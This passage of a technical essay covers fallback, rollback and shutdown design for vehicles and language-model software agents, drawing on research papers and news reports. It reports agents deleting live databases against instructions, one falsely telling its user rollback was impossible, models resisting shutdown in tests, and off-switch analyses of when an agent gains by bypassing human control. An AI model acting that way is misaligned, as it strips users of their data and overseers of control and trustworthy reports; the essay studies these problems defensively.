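The weak point of the 95% figure in a real emergency is its assumption that future faults come from the same mix as the test faults. Shojaei's controller recovered from 94% to 98% of faults within the range used in training. Beyond that range, even a retrained version recovered from only 57% to 67%. No deadline could give a 95% chance of recovery there, because the controller failed to recover from a third or more of the faults. Adding four times as much data from the original range made performance worse, while training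 on a broader range of faults helped.

The figure is also an average, so a rare fault that always defeats the controller could be among the other 5%. If engineers retrain the controller, they have to recalibrate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for conformal bounds on the errors of learned motion models, where a new controller changes the data the bound depends on.

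An unfamiliar fault doesn't have to cause an accident, because the backup still takes over at the deadline. But a deadline based on recovery times may come too late for the backup to work. A spacecraft that spins faster every second might leave the recoverable set before the deadline. The system should therefore switch to the backup at the deadline or just before the state leaves the recoverable set, whichever comes first.

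Engineers can also prove a limit on recovery time instead of estimating it. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) shows how to build shields that guarantee recovery within a fixed time. The proof assumes a single temporary fault that matches one of the engineers' fault models, so it doesn't cover lasting damage or a second fault during the recovery.

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a company wants evidence that its fallback fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 activations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent activations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.0001:

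(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000. At 100 activations a year, 30,000 would take three centuries.

Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the checker is a valid shortcut only if their failures are independent, and testing each one separately can't show that. About 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, so if each passed 300 tests, multiplying the two rates would give 1 in 10,000.

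A better test is to collect dangerous manoeuvres that the model actually proposed and count how many the checker misses. Out of 300, an independent checker from the earlier example would miss about 3, while one that shared a tenth of its failures with the model would miss about 32. A few hundred cases are enough to reveal a serious common cause of failure, but not to prove that none exists.

The activations must also be representative of future emergencies. The San Francisco blackout produced more than 1,500 stalled cars in a day, but they had nearly the same cause, so engineers can learn little from them about sensor failures. The 7,565 obstacle observations in the Perception Simplex test would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 if they were independent, but they came from only 16 scenes, and many were repeated views of the same obstacle. The Synergistic Simplex test had ten runs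 without a collision, which is consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%.

A company can easily simulate 30,000 activations, but simulation alone can't show that they are representative of real emergencies. Suppose a simulator perfectly reproduces 99% of real emergencies, and the fallback fails in a tenth of the rest. The missing cases alone would add 1 failure per 1,000 real emergencies, ten times the target, no matter how many simulations the company runs.

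Test results also depend on how researchers introduce faults. In the Synergistic Simplex driving tests, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so the car behaved as if it had overlooked the obstacle. This was a fair test of the response, but the lidar was working normally. Whatever makes a real car overlook an obstacle, such as fog, could also weaken its lidar. Simulations would give better evidence about shared failures if researchers degraded all the sensors together, and real recordings could show whether the simulated damage was realistic.

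### Does a fixed fallback avoid the problem?

A fixed fallback also needs a monitor to trigger it. If the monitor misses 1% of dangers, no recovery starts in those cases, whichever design the car uses. In the earlier example, a bad proposal gets past the checker in another 0.11%. If those figures were typical, improving the monitor would do more good than banning the learned model.

Physical damage is a particularly hard case for the trigger. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers an aircraft that would switch automatically to a special controller after damage. He thinks that nobody could certify the automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one. He prefers a simplex design, in which the untrusted controller runs under the protection of a certified one.

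A fixed fallback shares some weaknesses with a learned one but avoids others. The table compares a straight stop with a manoeuvre that a model chooses or generates.

| What goes wrong | Straight stop | Chosen or generated manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses the danger | The car doesn't stop | The manoeuvre doesn't start |
| The car misjudges its distance from an obstacle | It may brake too late | It may start too late or steer into the obstacle |
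| The cameras fail after the trigger | The car keeps braking | The model and checker may both overlook an obstacle |
| The main computer crashes after the trigger | A separate brake controller can finish the stop | A separate computer must hold a complete, checked plan |

The main advantage of the fixed stop is that, once triggered, it needs very little information to finish. A single braking manoeuvre is also much easier to model accurately than everything a learned planner might propose. The stop can still endanger the traffic behind.

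A system can also check whether its recovery worked. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) tests this in a self-repairing system for networked sensors and small computers. The false-recovery rate was 1.1% with a final check that service had returned, and 7.4% without it. Such a check comes too late for a car that has already swerved into a lorry. It is far more useful in software, where a system can sometimes undo a failed repair.

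## Rollback and repair by software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. When a command does damage, the surrounding system can sometimes restore files and databases to an earlier recorded state, which is called *rollback*. A car that has swerved into a lorry has no equivalent way to undo the collision.

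All three fallback designs have software versions.

| Design | Recovery action in software | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Restore one set snapshot, such as last night's backup | Engineers, in advance |
| Menu | Restore one of several checkpoints, or run compensating actions prepared for each step | A rule, a person or a model |
| Generated | Write and run new commands that repair the damage | A model |

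A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's state at one moment. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot that the system takes while the agent works, often after every command. A *compensating action*, such as refunding a payment, offsets an effect that the system can't erase.

Restoring a fixed snapshot is simple but can discard valid data. If a shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent damages it at 3 p.m., restoring the backup also erases fifteen hours of genuine orders. More frequent checkpoints reduce that loss, but then a person or a program has to choose which one to restore.

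A learned model can also help write the list of recovery actions to choose from. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, which generates a compensating action for each step while planning the work. If a step fails, SagaLLM runs these actions in reverse order. Because the actions exist before a failure, engineers have time to test them on a copy of the system.

### One order, three effects

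Suppose a shop's agent handles an order for a $120 lamp. It charges the customer's card, edits the shop's database and emails a confirmation. The edit marks the order as paid and reduces the stock from 10 lamps to 9. The agent then finds that it used the wrong customer's account.

| Effect | Does a snapshot of the agent's computer undo it? | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the agent's own files | Yes | None needed | Nothing |
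| Database edit | Only if the database is on that computer | Cancel the order and return one lamp to stock | Decisions that others made from the wrong figures |
| Card charge | No | Refund $120 | Any fees, and the days the customer went without the money |
| Email | No | Send a correction | The customer may have read the email and acted on it |

Undoing the database edit carelessly can do new damage. Suppose someone else buys a lamp before the agent notices its mistake, and the stock drops from 9 to 8. Restoring the old value of 10 would wipe out that sale. Adding one lamp gives 9, which is correct. The undo therefore has to reverse the agent's own change rather than restore the old value.

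The sequence of the compensating actions matters too. If the agent had also created a customer account and placed the order under it, it would have to cancel the order before deleting the account. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that uses a log of the agent's actions to work out which ones depended on others, and compensates the dependent ones first.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. The email in the lamp example would be non-compensable. A shop that sends thousands of confirmations would probably have to authorise routine ones in advance.

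A simpler precaution is to leave the irreversible step until last. If each step fails 2% of the time and the email goes out first, about 4% of orders will need an apology, because one of the other two steps will fail. If the email goes last, it isn't sent when either of those steps fails. This wouldn't help with the wrong account, though, because the agent noticed that mistake only after sending the email.

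### How a blind retry charges twice

Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge the card and gets no answer. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the card and its reply was lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If it sends the request again, it completes the sale in the first case and charges the customer $240 in the second.

Conventional software avoids this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label on each request. The payment service carries out the first request with a given key and ignores repeats. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protection can fail with an agent, because its model writes the request from scratch each time. If software derives the key from the wording, "lamp, order 1842" and "order 1842: one lamp" will have different keys, and the service will treat them as two purchases.

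Rollback can cause the same problem. If the system restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, the charge disappears from the agent's notes but remains in the bank's records. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which an agent restored by current rollback frameworks could repeat a payment.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* retries automatically when an error code suggests a temporary problem. That is sensible for reading a file, but retrying a payment is safe only if the payment service can recognise a repeat. Ordinary code can handle this without a learned model. It can build an idempotency key from the order number, store the key where rollback won't affect it, and check with the payment service what happened to the earlier attempt before trying again.

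### Planarian: recording how to undo each step

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, present a system that restores an agent's own computer and the outside services it has changed to the same point in time. The agent's local commands run in an isolated environment, and Planarian can copy all the files and running programs there. Requests to an outside database go through an intermediary program, which handles each one as follows:

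1. It checks whether it can make the request reversible. If it can't, it refuses the request.
2. It saves the rows that the request will change.
3. It makes the change and notes which rows were new.
4. It adds the matching compensating action to a log.

The database treats steps 2 and 3 as a single transaction, so a change can't go through without the information needed to undo it. To roll back, Planarian runs the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the local files and programs.

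The refusal in step 1 is the main safety feature because it stops the agent from taking an outside action without a known way to undo it. It also limits what the agent can do, since the prototype's intermediary supports only databases that use SQL, the standard database language. In the lamp example, it could handle the database edit, but someone would have to write the procedure for refunding the card, and no procedure can unsend the email.

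Saving old rows also has the stock problem. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else's actions affect the data the agent can read or change. That assumption would fail in a busy shop, where restoring the old row would erase the other customer's sale.

The system added only 1% to completion time on system administration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks in which it also tracked the remote changes. In the game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier checkpoints scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as high. Some of the gain may have come from snapshots altering the games' timing, since a version that took snapshots but couldn't roll back also beat the ordinary agent. Games are also a favourable test, because losing a life in Mario has no effect outside the computer.

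### Who picks the restore point?

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose which checkpoint to return to. The system records a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it reads short descriptions of the checkpoints, picks one and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the agent's conversation to that point and adds the note.

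On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only carry on from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When 50 stuck runs were each continued both ways from identical copies, AgentRewind rescued 15 and carrying on rescued 4.

A second test, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, allows a comparison with a fixed snapshot.

| Recovery action | Tasks completed |
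|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 78.7% |
| Return to the start, with notes from earlier attempts | 70.8% |
| Return to a checkpoint the agent picks | 83.1% |

Always returning to the start did worse than having no rollback. For example, in one engineering task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. A wrong setting overwrote those six. When the agent carried on, it could make new broken files but couldn't recover the originals. Restarting restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment just before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

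These tests are stronger evidence for having checkpoints than for letting a model pick one. They don't compare the agent's picks with a simple rule, such as returning to the last checkpoint that passed the most checks. In Terminal-Bench, the lead over carrying on is only about four tasks out of 89, which could be chance. In the engineering tasks, an automatic checker reported which requirement the agent had failed, and most office work has no such checker.

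Rollback-Induced Reflection gives the agent less authority. In this system, which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, describe, the agent can only request a rollback, and a separate reviewer model decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the work at intervals, more often when it seems to be going badly, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. If the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector model finds the stretch of work that probably caused the failure and looks for the restore point

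r* = the latest checkpoint i at which the cause of the failure is absent

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint would discard good work, and rolling back to a later one would leave the obstacle in place. The system improved average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods it was compared with.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the best result available with a free choice of restore point is at least as good as the best with a restricted choice. This is true of any larger set of options, but the proof doesn't show that the selector will find the best one. The reviewer and selector are language models too, so they may misread a situation in the same way as the agent.

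If an agent has changed only its own isolated files, every checkpoint is a safe option, because restoring the wrong one just wastes time. If the agent has also made a payment, restoring a checkpoint from before that payment could lead to a second charge.

Picking a good restore point doesn't help if the agent then repeats its mistake. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and no human checked its judgements. By the model's assessment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. AgentRewind's notes might prevent some of these repeats by giving the agent new information.

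The same study suggests that noticing the error is often harder than undoing it. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them.

### STRATUS: repair, check and undo

In a cloud outage, the damage may have nothing to do with the agent, and there may be no good state to restore. An agent then has to devise a repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let language models do this on condition that the system can undo whatever they try. They measure the severity of an outage as

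μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A total crash has infinite severity.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the current state. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures the severity again. STRATUS keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before and undoes it otherwise. In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while under way and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes it, which returns the severity to 15.

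The safety proof is by induction, much like the one for black-box simplex. Each repair starts from a severity no higher than the original. A repair that STRATUS keeps has not raised severity, and undoing a repair returns severity to its previous value. So severity never ends up above its starting level, whatever repairs the model chooses.

Black-box simplex checks a plan before the aircraft flies it, whereas STRATUS runs the repair on the live system and then checks the result. In the faulty upgrade, the outage was twice as severe until the undo finished, and customers would have noticed. The proof covers only the states before and after each repair, so it does not account for this temporary harm.

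It also assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that the outage doesn't get worse by itself in the meantime. The severity score has to include everything that matters, because a repair that wiped customer records might clear every alert. STRATUS guards against this by refusing commands it can't reverse or replacing them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss some destructive commands and that a perfect undo is hard to build.

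They tested the contribution of the undo on 13 simulated outages, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Outages fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Failed repairs left behind changes that made later repairs less likely to work. The test is small, but the difference is large, which suggests that reliably undoing a failed repair can help more than giving the model extra attempts.

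STRATUS fixed nine of a second set of 18 outages, but in eight cases it relied on a quirk of the test, where restarting the affected software removed the simulated fault. A real configuration error would remain after a restart, so the result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably need fewer attempts.

The undo reverses the recorded changes one by one, starting with the most recent, and involves no learned judgement. STRATUS therefore combines generated actions, which are checked, with a fixed last resort, and most of its measured advantage came from the fixed part. Evidence from real operations is still scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, found that support for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

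### The Kiro and Replit incidents

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

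Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls," and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption was brief, affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage at AWS entirely false.

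The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The newspaper's sources describe a bad choice of recovery action, and Amazon describes a failure to block it. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Deleting and rebuilding is a good repair for a disposable test copy, so the agent may have picked a reasonable action but applied it in the wrong environment. Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which adds a human checker.

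In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app on the coding platform Replit when its agent deleted his live database despite his instructions to freeze all changes. The agent then told him that rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

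If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. A backup system can list which restore points exist, so users and agents should check that list rather than rely on a model's output.

Journalists reported similar incidents in 2026. In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to the Russian-language article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

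Such reports can't show how common the problem is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of successful runs. Cyera also sells protection against this kind of damage.

The July incident also shows that having a backup doesn't guarantee a working rollback. A snapshot is useful only if it is recent, complete and stored where the agent can't alter or delete it. An agent that can delete both the database and its backups can make its own last-resort recovery impossible.

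### What a restore can leave behind

Rollback may fail even when it restores every file. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a complete rollback must also cover the agent's conversation, its long-term memory and the temporary data on the server that runs the model. Many systems don't attempt this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

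Temporary data is the easiest part of a rollback to overlook. As a model processes a conversation, its server can save intermediate calculations in a *cache* to avoid repeating them at the next step. If an application deletes a rejected step from the conversation but keeps using the same cache, the model's next answer may still depend on the deleted text.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether the cache left over from a deleted step could change an important decision. An agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient after the application had rejected and deleted a step that named a different one. They ran nine variations on each of seven model families. In 25 of the 63 cases, the leftover cache caused the agent to send the file to the wrong recipient. When they rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation, this did not happen in any of the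 cases.

The comparison isolates the effect of the cache well, because the model received the same new text in both versions. How much the problem matters in practice depends on the system. Two model families went wrong in all nine variations, while three never did. The problem arises only where a session keeps its cache after a rollback, and some common types of server cache avoid it because they reuse only text that is still in the request. It also takes little to fix. But a user who inspected the conversation would see nothing wrong, and the problem persisted when the researchers used a popular framework's official rollback function.

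AgentRewind's tests show that a partial restore can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's conversation but not its files, its success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never rolled back. The files no longer matched the agent's record of what it had done. A system that can't restore everything may therefore do better to leave the agent's conversation intact and tell it which changes remain.

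### How far the parallel with vehicles goes

Software fallbacks share several weaknesses with vehicle fallbacks. A monitor still has to detect the failure, and a checker can still miss problems that its measurements leave out. When the agent confused the live and test databases, every later choice depended on that mistake, as happens when a car misreads a scene.

The biggest difference is how much harm a bad choice does. Suppose again that a learned selector avoids 60% of the harm from a bad default and spoils 5% of good ones. The table uses the break-even formula from the section on tests in driving and at sea to show how often the default must be harmful before the selector is worth using.

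| Harm from a spoiled default, relative to a harmful default | Break-even share of harmful defaults |
|---|---|
| 4 times as much (the car example) | 25% |
| One tenth as much, because the system can undo the choice | 0.8% |
| 100 times as much, because the effect is permanent and severe | 89% |

If its actions can be reliably undone, the learned selector is worth using even when the default action does harm in only one fallback in 100. The same selector is a poor choice if its mistakes are permanent and severe, so whether to use it depends more on the particular command than on the model's overall accuracy.

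Software also lets an agent test repairs before choosing one, whereas a car gets one attempt at a swerve. Planarian can make several copies of an agent's environment and try a different repair in each. It can't copy an outside service that has no way to branch its own data, so it blocks the extra copies from using that service. An agent could test the lamp shop's database edit if the database supported branching, but it couldn't test a customer's reaction to an email. A copy may also lack the live traffic that caused an outage.

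Pausing is also usually less harmful in software, so a fixed pause is a much better default there than a stop in a live lane is for a car. An agent that stops while writing a report, for example, does no harm by waiting an hour for a person. Pausing is less attractive during a cloud outage, when customers remain without service, or halfway through a transaction. If the lamp agent pauses after charging the card but before recording the order, the customer has paid for a lamp that nobody knows to send. The system should therefore finish or compensate for the transaction before it pauses, using steps that engineers have prepared for each point where the agent might stop.

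## Shutting down a software agent: who decides whether and how

Steps prepared for winding down a transaction are useful only if something triggers them and carries them out. With a software agent, that could mean relying on the agent itself when it is the component that has gone wrong. The agent has information about its unfinished tasks that is useful in deciding how to stop. But if its decision-making is faulty, it shouldn't decide whether to stop.

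Designers can let one party decide whether to stop an agent and another decide how. A person or a monitor can order the stop, and the agent or a prewritten program can then clean up. Designers can also let the agent stop itself, as long as it can't veto a stop that someone else has ordered.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories for how a machine stops. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for robot arms, and each has a rough equivalent for a software agent.

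| Category | Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Revoke the agent's access and kill its process |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or reverse the current transaction, then revoke access and end the process |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the agent and preserve its state |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a machine may use stop categories 0 and 1 in an emergency, but not category 2. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent still has its access and could do more damage if something resumes it too early. Pausing suits an agent that is waiting for a person's answer better than one that is misbehaving.

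The power cut in a category 1 stop is time-delayed, according to wenglor. An agent's controlled stop needs a time limit too. The supervising software might give the agent 20 seconds to wind down and then revoke its access whether or not it has finished. The immediate kill is then the last-resort action.

### What an immediate kill leaves behind

Suppose an agent is changing a shop's database password. It sets the new password in the database and then has to enter it in the website's settings. If a supervisor kills the agent between these steps, the website can't reach the database and the shop goes offline, even though the agent made no mistake. If the new password existed only in the agent's memory, restarting the agent won't help, and an engineer has to set another one.

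A controlled stop avoids this, but it lets a misbehaving agent run for longer. Let p be the chance that the stop catches the agent in the middle of a transaction, D the cost of repairing a half-finished transaction, h the harm the agent does per second, and t the length of a controlled stop in seconds. If a controlled stop leaves nothing to repair, killing the agent at once is better when

h·t > p·D

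If killing an agent immediately has a 10% chance of interrupting a transaction, which would cost $500 to repair, and winding it down takes 20 seconds, the kill is better when the agent is doing more than $2.50 of harm per second. The agent that reportedly wiped a company's database in nine seconds would have finished before a 20-second wind-down was complete.

Killing the process may not stop everything it started. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns of hazards while a machine coasts to rest. Similarly, a software agent may have already sent a payment request to the bank or launched a job on another computer. Revoking the agent's access before killing the process stops such jobs from using its credentials, but also prevents the agent from repairing anything. One solution is to revoke the agent's access immediately and have a separate wind-down program, with its own limited credentials,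 finish or reverse the transaction.

### The off-switch game

An agent might also leave its off switch alone because it expects people to use the switch well. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this would happen. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether a certain action would help. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

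Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Turning itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the judge blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether its proposed action would be good or bad.

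Real judges make mistakes. If the judge gets a share ε of both good and bad actions wrong, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This falls below 2 when the judge errs more than 40% of the time, and acting at once then looks better. With these payoffs, the break-even error rate always equals the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is harmful, as long as the robot thinks the action is more likely to help than harm.

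| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot also stops deferring when people most need the switch. Suppose a good result is worth 10, a bad one −10, and being switched off 0. The robot is 99% confident of a good result, but the true chance is 60%, and the judge it would defer to errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

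Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more readily but is less useful.

### Why deference isn't a guarantee

In this game, the robot defers because of its beliefs, so it may stop deferring if they change. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might also not defer because it does not value learning or is not certain to learn what people actually want.

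An agent may also know something that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two operating system versions is running, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Value of running old-version code | Value of running new-version code |
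|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. Bypassing the user can therefore raise the average payoff even when the user is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

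The assistant can remedy this by telling the user which code it has. The user can then make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can leave the whole decision to a rational human if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also show that partial remedies, such as limited communication or giving the human more information, can lead the agent to defer less under the best policy.

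*The Veto Variable* (2026) proposes treating human override as a cost that applies whatever the agent's goal is. This would make deference depend less on the agent's beliefs about its goal. If the cost is finite, though, a large enough expected gain could still outweigh it.

The simplex architecture doesn't have this weakness because the monitor can take control regardless of what the main controller calculates. Operators can get a similar guarantee for an agent by keeping the switch out of its reach, for example on a separate computer whose credentials the agent doesn't have. The off-switch game assumes that the robot can bypass the switch, but engineers can often prevent this. Prevention is harder when the agent's job is to administer the computers that its supervisor runs on.

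### Learning from interruptions

An agent that can't disable its off switch may still learn to avoid situations in which people use it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of bringing a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

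Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than part of its task. The robot follows a separate *interruption policy*, such as stepping back from a cliff edge, but should learn as if nobody will interrupt it again.

Some common learning methods already do this. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ × (value of the best next action)

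where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. Another method, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually takes. Suppose r is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, but an interruption forces the robot to take one worth 0. Q-learning moves its estimate towards 9, while Sarsa moves it towards 0 and so learns to avoid what led to the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

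The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the agent keeps exploring them. It also requires that the agent have some chance of continuing despite an interruption signal, because otherwise it might never explore enough. That chance shrinks over time, but an operator of dangerous equipment may not accept it during training.

"Safely" here refers only to what the agent learns. Engineers still have to choose an interruption policy that is safe to carry out, which in this framework is fixed separately from the agent's learned behaviour. The result also offers little protection with a language model that isn't learning from rewards as it works. Such a model can read about a planned shutdown and account for it in its plans.

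### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed. In one theorem, the agent cares about the results of its choices but not about whether it interfered with the button, so it will try to prevent the press if it expects a better result from staying on.

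Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out the effect of asking the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing might do harm.

This is a good objection to the claim that shutdown must be difficult, but it doesn't guarantee operators that an agent will stop, because the agent still has to interpret the request correctly and give it weight. Thorstad is disputing the use of these theorems to argue that AI threatens human survival, whereas the operator of a payment agent needs it to stop in much more ordinary situations.

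Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report in *ShutdownMod* that some models resist shutdown in tests. They also found that when agents couldn't check a request's source, the models that best obeyed genuine stop requests were the easiest to stop with fake ones. Supervising software should therefore authenticate stop requests and enforce the stop itself, so that neither step depends on the model's judgement.

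One proposed solution is to train agents to prefer one outcome over another only when both take the same length of time. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its own operation. Thorstad describes tests by Cullen and colleagues in small grid worlds, where agents trained this way learned to collect coins efficiently without favouring longer games.

He objects that the trained agent passes up useful chances to run longer. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent steps on a certain square, and the longer game offers more coins. The trained agent chooses the longer game only about half the time, however many extra coins it offers. This matters for a robot that should recharge its battery to finish a job. It matters less where the operator decides how long the agent runs.

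*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the shutdown instruction part of what the human communicates, and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task. This resembles separating the decision about whether to stop from the decision about how to do the work.

### Interruption mechanisms for production agents

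Operators often need something milder than a shutdown. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes six kinds of interruption. The examples below apply them to an agent that handles refunds.

| Interruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | Hold a refund while the system rechecks the agent's permissions |
| Escalate | Ask a manager to approve a $5,000 refund |
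| Narrow | Let the agent read orders but no longer issue refunds |
| Modify | Replace a customer's card number with a harmless reference code |
| Defer | Wait until the bank confirms the original payment, up to a deadline |
| Rollback | Return to a checkpoint and reverse a duplicate refund |

The supervising software can step in at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system seals its record of the action. The most important is when a command leaves the system, because blocking the command is enough until then, but afterwards the system needs a compensating action.

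Pause corresponds to a category 2 stop, and rollback can provide the wind-down in a category 1 stop. None of the six actions kills the process. The closest are pausing the agent indefinitely and removing all its permissions, so an operator would still need a separate kill switch.

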